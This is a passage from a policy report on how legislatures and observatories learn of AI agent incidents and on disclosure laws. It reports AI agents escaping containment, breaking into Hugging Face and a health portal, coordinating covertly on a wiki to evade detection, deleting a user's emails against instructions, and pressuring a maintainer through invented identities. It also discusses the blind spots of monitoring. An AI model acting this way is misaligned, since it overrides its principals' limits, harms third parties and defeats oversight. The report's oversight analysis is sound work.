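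A subpoena in August would have gained little time on the wiki, since a full answer by the 24 August deadline would have come only 11 days before the researchers published. It would have been more useful for revealing incidents that outsiders could not find. In late September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the national health portal in June. The government was not told until September, according to CPO Magazine.

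Rep. Casar had sent a similar letter to Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not say how often its agents had gone beyond their limits in the past year, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), a statement from his office.

### The report to the European Commission

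On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but it would not say when the report arrived. If OpenAI reported before 4 September, a European regulator may have known about the wiki while Congress had only a footnote; if it reported afterwards, the researchers' publication may have prompted it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, which nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can determine without the date.

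The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that companies send such reports to the Commission and national authorities, not to the public. So even a prompt report would not have warned the owners of other wikis, or any legislature, unless the Commission had passed the news on.

OpenAI explained its silence in a statement on 5 September. It had treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident, because the agents had compromised two companies' systems, and had disclosed its role within a day. It regarded the wiki as misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its makers did not intend. The company said that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question" and had already described similar behaviour in technical publications. It added that misalignment had begun to have new kinds of effect on the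 outside world only in 2026, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the field had a standard for reporting it.

OpenAI now thought it was "past time" to define one, according to Gizmodo. It promised a framework within weeks and said it was working on the subject with dozens of regulators. It was also still notifying others whom its models had affected less significantly. An OpenAI spokesperson had earlier told Reuters that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident, and that the company had acted in good faith and disclosed the relevant incidents.

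Part of this is persuasive. The Next Web, which is otherwise critical, accepts that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit the categories of harm in the EU code that OpenAI has signed. If a company published every odd thing its models did in training, the important cases would be harder to find. But the lack of a standard explains only why OpenAI did not volunteer the information in June. By 10 August, 29 members of Congress had told OpenAI exactly what they wanted to know, so it no longer needed a standard to decide whether to answer.

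### The Senate hearing and the lawsuits

On 9 September, in response to the wiki story, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an investigation, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue AI Agents* (2026)). He sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

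Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote to Altman the same day. He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment, every website they had used, and the date the company learned of those sites. He had good reason to ask for lists, because an OpenAI employee had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal also asked about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September and acknowledged was harder to monitor. METR and Redwood had reconstructed the July attack largely from the models' written reasoning, and if newer models reveal less of it, future investigators will have less evidence.

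Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists as an official proceeding. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The senators instead heard from outsiders, including Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Chris Painter, METR's president. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

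Painter told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He could supply some of it because his colleagues had read the transcripts, but METR's agreement with OpenAI had covered only the July attack. The senators needed a witness from OpenAI to explain the wider pattern that Blumenthal and Casar were asking about. Truman's committee was in much the same position in 1943, when only the officials who ran the Pasco plant could explain it.

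On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It asked for an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and sought no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach had been serious.

California itself then sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Unlike Casar and Ryan, the state can use a civil case to demand OpenAI's documents and question its employees under oath, and a judge can enforce those demands. If the case gets that far, the state could ask for the internal reports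 from late May and for any record of who visited DseWiki on 21 June. OpenAI could ask the judge to keep such records confidential. If the judge agreed, the state might know the answers to Casar's questions but not be free to share them with Congress.

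## Observatories that track AI from public data

When volunteers found messages from OpenAI's agents on a German wiki in August 2026, several organisations were already collecting public evidence about AI full time, but none had reported the messages. These observatories rely on news articles, users' online complaints, or physical and financial traces such as data centres and company accounts.

### Monitors that read the news

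The OECD launched its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system has led to harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Software does almost all the work, in steps that the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out:

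1. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening.
2. A small language model goes through about 1,000 AI-related groups a day and discards those that seem to involve no incident or hazard. A larger model checks the rest.
3. A third model writes a title, a summary and details such as the country, using three articles from prominent outlets.
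4. The same model compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merges it with any that describes the same event.

The OECD monitor covers far more of the world's press than any staff could read, and by the autumn of 2026 it held about 17,600 entries. The OECD does not independently check the articles. OpenAI made all three models that the OECD names, though the OECD may have replaced them since.

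The OECD's monitor handled the wiki episode badly. It has two entries dated 4 September 2026, the day Reuters broke the story. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* puts the start of the events in May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. The agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May 2026, as Willison sets out. Reuters had written "this spring", so the model probably guessed the year. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), followed two days later and combined the wiki episode with the attack on Hugging Face.

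The merging step therefore failed, so anyone counting entries would count the episode three times. A reader who saw only the first entry would conclude that OpenAI's agents had been loose for more than three years. The entries also can't be used to measure detection delay, because they carry the date of the press report, which makes the delay appear to be zero days instead of 103.

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database with human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to date a record by the event and to use the publication date only as a last resort. Editors add later articles about the same event to the existing record. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and they keep mere risks apart from incidents. Like the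 OECD, they do not determine whether an allegation is true. They made one record of the wiki episode, with three reports attached, and the database's *DSEWiki* page gives the correct date, 24 May 2026.

Careful editing limits the AI Incident Database's size and speed. It held more than 750 incidents in 2024 (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024), and its numbering had reached 1,697 by the autumn of 2026, about a tenth of the OECD's total (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). One record describes how, on 23 February 2026, an AI agent kept deleting the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, after she told it to stop. Judging by the record's number, the editors added it after 1 June, more than three months later.

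The database is also a poor guide to how often AI incidents happen. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 records that editors added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern manipulated media in Kosovo, because Atherton had become curious about coverage of its election and worked backwards through the local press. Only 11 concern AI agents and cybersecurity. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency, but other trackers build on the same records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to sort the records by type and severity, but sorting cannot add incidents that the editors never recorded.

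The OECD's study of its own monitor, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Because the entries come from media reports, a rising share for deepfakes may mean more deepfakes or more interest in them. Such monitors are useful to a committee looking for examples of harm or for harms the press neglects, but they cannot warn of something that no journalist has found.

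### Complaints that users post on X

The Loss of Control Observatory searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts in which people show an AI system deceiving them or ignoring their instructions, so it does not depend on journalists to report cases. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

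Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) explain the method and its first results, for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, in *Scheming in the wild*. They looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the people in charge, and for related behaviour such as getting round a restriction. They collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A screenshot or link shows what the system wrote, not only what the user thought of it.

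| Stage | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

A cheap language model first screened the posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, then read the text and images of each remaining post and scored it from 0 to 9. The researchers told it to choose the lower score when unsure and to assume an ordinary error unless scheming was the more plausible explanation. Software merged posts about the same event, and the researchers checked 14 widely shared cases by hand.

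To test the scoring, two people independently rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their joint view was 0.77. These scores are respectable, but 52 posts are too few to show how many false cases got through. Only about one in 200 of the screened posts passed, so if the model had wrongly accepted one post in 400, about 460 of the 895, or half, would be mistakes.

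Most of the cases are also minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, which the researchers gave when the evidence was partial, the behaviour was small in scope or the source was somewhat doubtful. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected an agent's proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used free software library, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Other agents deleted databases and personal files. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the most harmful cases may have been blunders rather than scheming.

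The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, or 4.9 times. The researchers compared this with two measures of how much people were posting. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7 times, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3 times. Dividing incidents by screened posts gives

65 ÷ 31,159 ≈ 0.21 per cent in the first month

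319 ÷ 53,449 ≈ 0.60 per cent in the last month

The share of complaints with good evidence therefore almost tripled. This rules out the simplest objection, that people were merely posting more about AI.

The comparison does not control for how much people used AI. Several companies released new agents during those months, and an agent that can delete files gives its user more to report than a chatbot does. The share would rise if people moved from chatbots to agents, even if no system became less obedient. Calculating a rate would require the total number of hours that agents worked, which only the companies know. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use and changing reporting habits among the possible causes of the rise.

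The later figures need the same caution. Sina's Chinese-language report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) says the Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 in the year so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented July as a peak. But the researchers had already counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, so unless they changed their method in between, July only returned to the late-winter level, and the near-doubling mostly reflects a low count in June.

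The true number of incidents is probably much higher. Most cases come from software developers, as Eastern Eye notes, and a case is recorded only if somebody notices the behaviour, sees that it matters and posts it publicly. People bound by an employer's confidentiality rules usually cannot post. Even so, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their cases, so the Observatory adds evidence that news monitors miss. It can also show that a behaviour known from laboratory tests occurs in ordinary use.

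The Observatory is much weaker at tracking systems that have no customers. OpenAI's agents were in training when they filled the wiki, so no user could complain. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, took this as a sign that agents are hard to contain. The Observatory's researchers want companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves.

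### Data centres, chips and share prices

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates how much computing power AI companies have, which limits how large a model they can train and how many copies they can run. In November 2025 Epoch published a database of large American AI data centres, based on satellite images, permits and company announcements. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so Epoch's researchers use the fans and cooling towers around a building to estimate how much power the operator expects to use. Epoch also estimates how many chips companies have bought by dividing the chip makers' reported revenue by likely prices.

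The xAI site in Memphis, where campaigners photographed 35 gas turbines in 2025, shows how this kind of estimate works. (The calculation here is a simplified illustration, not Epoch's own.) The campaigners put the turbines' combined capacity at about 420 megawatts. The site's main chip, Nvidia's H100, needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of servers, networking and cooling is included. Operators keep some turbines in reserve, so suppose that three quarters of the capacity was in use:

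420,000 kW × 0.75 ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 225,000 chips

The estimate ranges from 140,000 to 323,000 chips if xAI used between half and all of the capacity and each chip needed 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts. It ignores any power from the public grid. xAI had announced about 200,000 chips in February 2025, which is within this range.

The next step is to estimate how large a model the chips could train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in training it usually achieves perhaps 30 per cent of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site could perform

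225,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7,800,000 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ operations

The total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁶ with 140,000 chips at 20 per cent for 60 days, and about 1.3 × 10²⁷ with 323,000 chips at 40 per cent for 120 days. The estimate could be off by roughly a factor of three in either direction, and each further assumption has widened that margin. Epoch attaches similar margins to its estimates of training runs. It calls an estimate "confident" if it sees a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is within a factor of three, "likely" if the same chance applies to a factor of ten, and "speculative" if it applies to a factor of thirty.

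A threefold error is too large for checking whether a company complied with a precise limit, but small enough to show a legislature which companies are building at the largest scale. Because builders clear land and apply for permits a year or more before the chips arrive, this is the only one of the three kinds of observatory that can detect a development before it happens.

What the buildings cannot show is just as important:

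- **Internal models.** Computing power shows that a company could train a very capable model but not whether it has done so. The unreleased model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face left no mark that a satellite could photograph.
- **Better algorithms.** Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate a data centre that never grows can do the work of one eight times its size after two years. With the ends of the range, the figure is anywhere from 3 to 28 times.
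- **What the computers do.** The same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Epoch estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 went on research, and only a minority on the final training of the models it released.

The database is also incomplete. When Epoch launched it, its sites accounted for about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide.

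Financial data can sometimes reveal a project's purpose when its buildings do not. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) describes how the economist Armen Alchian used share prices in 1954 to work out that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium as its fuel. He could do this because few companies produced lithium and few other events would have raised all their share prices at once. Investors now expect almost every large technology company to profit from AI, so a rise in these companies' share prices is weak evidence of what any laboratory has built.

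Atkinson and O'Bryan tested for government use of AI by running 3,068 official documents from ten American and Chinese sources through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. The scores were close to zero in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. China's internet regulator had the highest average, at 13 per cent of the text. The method needs no cooperation from the government concerned, which is useful because American agencies' public lists of their AI uses leave out defence and intelligence. But such detectors make mistakes, particularly across languages, and Pangram helped to fund the study. The results also cover only the use of AI to write documents such as press releases, which is far from the dangerous uses that a parliament would most want to know about.

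### Twelve traces and how easily outsiders can see them

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked whether open-source intelligence could detect AI systems operating outside human control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. They considered both an agent that escapes and gathers resources and an agent that an institution legitimately installed but that gradually does more than anyone intended. They then rated 12 traces by how feasible each is to observe and how much it would reveal.

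| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of disobedient or manipulative AI | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models for others | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other servers | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
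| Purchases, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked passwords and keys | High | Medium |
| Entries in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium |
| Typical habits of agents, such as their choice of web domains | Medium | Medium |
| Decisions that follow an unusual, non-human route | Medium | Medium |
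| Activity at a pace that no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

The ratings are expert judgements that nobody has tested against real cases. The first rating is less independent than it looks, because the study's expert adviser was Shaffer Shane, lead author on the Observatory's paper. Bollinger and colleagues openly name him as the adviser.

They are most hopeful about the third trace. Advanced models run on the servers of a few large cloud companies, so an escaped agent that needed such a model would have to keep contacting one of those companies. The paper describes this contact as something outsiders can monitor without special access, but acknowledges that the cloud companies are the ones who can see the traffic. The trace also wouldn't help detect a developer's internal agents, which run on computers the developer already controls and have no reason to contact anyone else's model.

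Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open-source methods are "complementary, not primary". Outsiders can spot anomalies and build a case for access to closed records, but they cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. AI companies hold the most informative records, such as a model's internal logs. Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body that is financially independent of AI developers, and formal arrangements for cloud companies to share data with it.

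The study, dated 23 June 2026, also notes that its framework remains untested against real incidents "because none have been confirmed". That was correct, but OpenAI's agents had by then been posting on the wiki for a month, so the evidence was already on a public website.

The wiki also offers a first test of the ratings. Its most obvious trace was the inhuman pace of the edits, which the study ranks last because ordinary bots behave the same way. The moderator did mistake the flood of edits for spam, which supports the low rank. The text of the messages and the server logs revealed much more, but neither fits neatly into the study's 12 traces, so an observatory that searched only for those would probably have missed them.

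### Warning levels borrowed from intelligence agencies

In 2024 a House of Lords committee complained that there were no agreed warning indicators for an AI catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a set. It adapts a method called "indications and warning", in which intelligence analysts decide in advance what signs would precede an attack and then watch for them. Writing the signs down beforehand makes them harder to explain away when they appear.

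The institute lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and gradually drifting away from intended behaviour. An "indicator" is a sign that would cause concern, and an "indication" is a documented case of it. The number and seriousness of the indications determine a warning level:

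- **Level 0:** no indicators observed anywhere.
- **Level 1:** indications only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** multiple incidents in real use, with consistent patterns across different settings.
- **Level 4:** widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
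- **Level 5:** control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work.

The scale had its first serious trial that summer. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology on 6 August 2026, covers the break-in at Hugging Face, three intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models during tests, and the unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen in its own tests. It places them all at Level 2 because the agents had reached real systems and the cases shared one indicator, the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

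That rating is open to argument. The analysts found the same enabling conditions in every case, including an open route to the internet and no real-time monitoring, which seems to match the consistent pattern of Level 3. In the worst British case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and the analysts counted three indicators, which is one of the criteria for Level 4. They had reasons to choose a lower level, since the incidents were few and the British institute found no resulting harm. But the published wording does not make clear whether a case must meet all of a level's criteria or only one. If the scale is meant to trigger action, this should be settled beforehand so that officials don't argue about the rating during an incident.

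The analysts also left out the Observatory's hundreds of cases from ordinary use. Many of those cases are weak, but together they look more like Level 3 than a few isolated incidents. An oversight body that adopted the scale would have to decide what quality of evidence counts, and someone would have to keep the tally up to date. Ritika Verma of the institute still thought in December that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what AI can do (Verma 2026, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*).

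All three sets of incidents in the August assessment became known because the organisations involved disclosed them. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after the news about Hugging Face. Six of the runs were affected, or about one in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April. The records of those runs were private, so no observatory could have searched them.

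## Laws that require AI developers to disclose

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records and chose to publish what it found. Disclosure laws take part of that choice away from companies. The European Union, California and New York have enacted such laws for developers of the most capable models, and a bill in the US Congress would do the same nationally. Under all four measures, the most revealing information goes to an executive agency, and legislatures get at most summaries, usually much later.

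### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. It also requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

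The AI Office can demand documents from a developer without waiting for a report. If the documents do not show whether the developer is complying, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office. The panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and it must give its facts and reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer that it needs for its work.

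None of the American laws creates a panel like this one, whose members can raise an alarm from outside the companies and have a way to obtain the companies' records. For example, the panel could have used the researchers' findings about the German wiki to justify a request for OpenAI's training logs. But its alerts go to the AI Office, which does not have to act on or publish them, and the Act does not entitle the European Parliament to a copy. The Commission could not enforce these duties with fines until 2 August 2026, after both OpenAI episodes.

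The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it largely leaves out models that developers use only in-house. For models on the market, the code asks developers to describe any use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that this clause does not specify what developers must disclose about such use.

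### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a report with each new model and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. In addition, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

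New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers do not yet have to report to New York. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

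### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened.

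Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit and register with the Under Secretary, who would publish a list of registered companies. Unlike a clinical trial registry, which lists experiments, this register would list only companies, so an oversight body could learn from it who was working at the frontier but not what they were training.

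Companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months.

The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* identifies as a weakness. If algorithms improve at the rate Epoch AI has estimated, a model trained with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ operations two years earlier. The newer model would fall well below the threshold, so its developer would not have to report on it.

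The bill's prospects are poor. In early September it was still with House committees (LegiScan 2026, *US HB9925*). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, had hoped for a committee vote that month and wanted to add language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that committees had approved had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any successor would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

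PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes a rival bill, proposed on 25 June, that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as breaches and incidents. Reports of capabilities could warn officials before anything went wrong. But the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives leaves the Commerce Secretary to decide by regulation which developers and models it covers, so no company would have to report until officials had written the rules.

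| | EU AI Act and code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force, with fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Not law |
| What triggers an incident report | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control, if someone is hurt; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Close to California's list | Unauthorised access to weights, or loss of control, even if nobody is hurt; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer |
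| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| What reaches the legislature | No duty to pass on incident reports | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028; copies of emergency orders |
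| What the public sees | Summary of training data; some summaries of safety documents under the code | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California | The same, plus redacted audits and a register of large developers |
| Highest ordinary penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | $1 million per violation per day |
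| Internal models | Largely outside if never marketed | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### What the duties have produced

The most visible result so far is the published frameworks, which let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. Anthropic released one for California in December 2025, before the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

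This kind of check works only on what a company decides to publish. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) points out that the developer would write its own framework, write the report and choose what to redact. A yearly audit would not solve this, because the auditor would check whether the company follows its framework, not whether its published report is complete. Khan wants fixed contents for each report, an unredacted copy for a regulator and someone to settle disputes over redactions. The FRONTIER Act would require the unredacted copy and a stated reason for each redaction, but it does not name anyone to hear outside challenges.

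The laws have revealed much less about incidents. The European Commission did not publish OpenAI's report on the wiki. Incident reports to California are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first summary for its legislature is not due until 2027. None of these laws required anyone to send a legislature an incident summary in 2026.

Voluntary cooperation produced more information that year. In May, METR published a report on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had given it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping test environments or hiding what they had done. A parliamentary researcher could have read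 the report two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but it depended on the cooperation of companies that were free to decline.

### Whether the laws would have covered OpenAI's agents

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents filled the German wiki with messages and when they broke into Hugging Face, but it probably did not require the company to report either incident. Nobody is known to have stolen the weights of an OpenAI model (the numbers it learns in training), and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Even the agent's break-in at Australia's health portal would not have met that test unless it had hurt someone.

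The deception trigger comes closest to covering the Hugging Face attack. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents in that attack had exchanged messages without permission, and the tests were meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the state could argue that a report was due. OpenAI could answer that agents cheating on a test did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

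American law still had some bearing on the episodes. Under SB 53, a company's framework must address the risk that an internal model will evade oversight, and California can penalise a company that does not follow its framework. OpenAI also had to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal risk, but nothing requires a developer to list in them every occasion on which its agents misbehaved.

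The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 would have come closer. It defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The wiki agents fit the first half of that definition well. Later amendments replaced the definition with wording close to California's.

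The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement that a loss of control hurt someone. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have qualified. The wiki is less clear because the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI regarded the episode as a research matter. If the term did cover the wiki and OpenAI's staff understood what was happening by 21 June, the report would have been due on 24 June, 72 days before the public found out. At up to $1 million a day, staying silent until then could have cost OpenAI $72 million.

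Even so, the report would have gone to the Under Secretary, who must restrict access to people with a specific need to know. State attorneys general who had opted in would also have seen it. Congress would have had to wait for a yearly report with anonymous totals, the first due by 1 January 2028, so Greg Casar, who wrote to OpenAI in August, would have been no better informed. A 72-hour deadline also does little when employees notice something odd but do not grasp its importance, as happened at OpenAI in late May, because the 72 hours begin only when the company has reason to believe an incident has occurred.

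In Europe, the attack on Hugging Face fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, whereas the wiki fits none of the categories well.

### Governments that do not pass information on

An oversight body can also lack information because its own government will not share it. In January 2026, a member of the UK Parliament asked in a written question whether the AI Security Institute had tested the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute tries to publish its results where it can (Parallel Parliament).

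The commercial argument is weak, since developers often announce such tests themselves. A better argument is that the institute depends on voluntary access, and a company might withdraw if ministers exposed its rivals for refusing. But in 2024 the Commons science committee asked for a list of refusals, and without one Parliament cannot judge whether voluntary access is working.

The American case is more serious because the government has kept the rules themselves secret. On 1 August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Three days later it discussed the document with several large technology companies but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (The Daily Signal, 2026) quotes Trahan, the lead Democratic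 sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, calling the decision disappointing. It also quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

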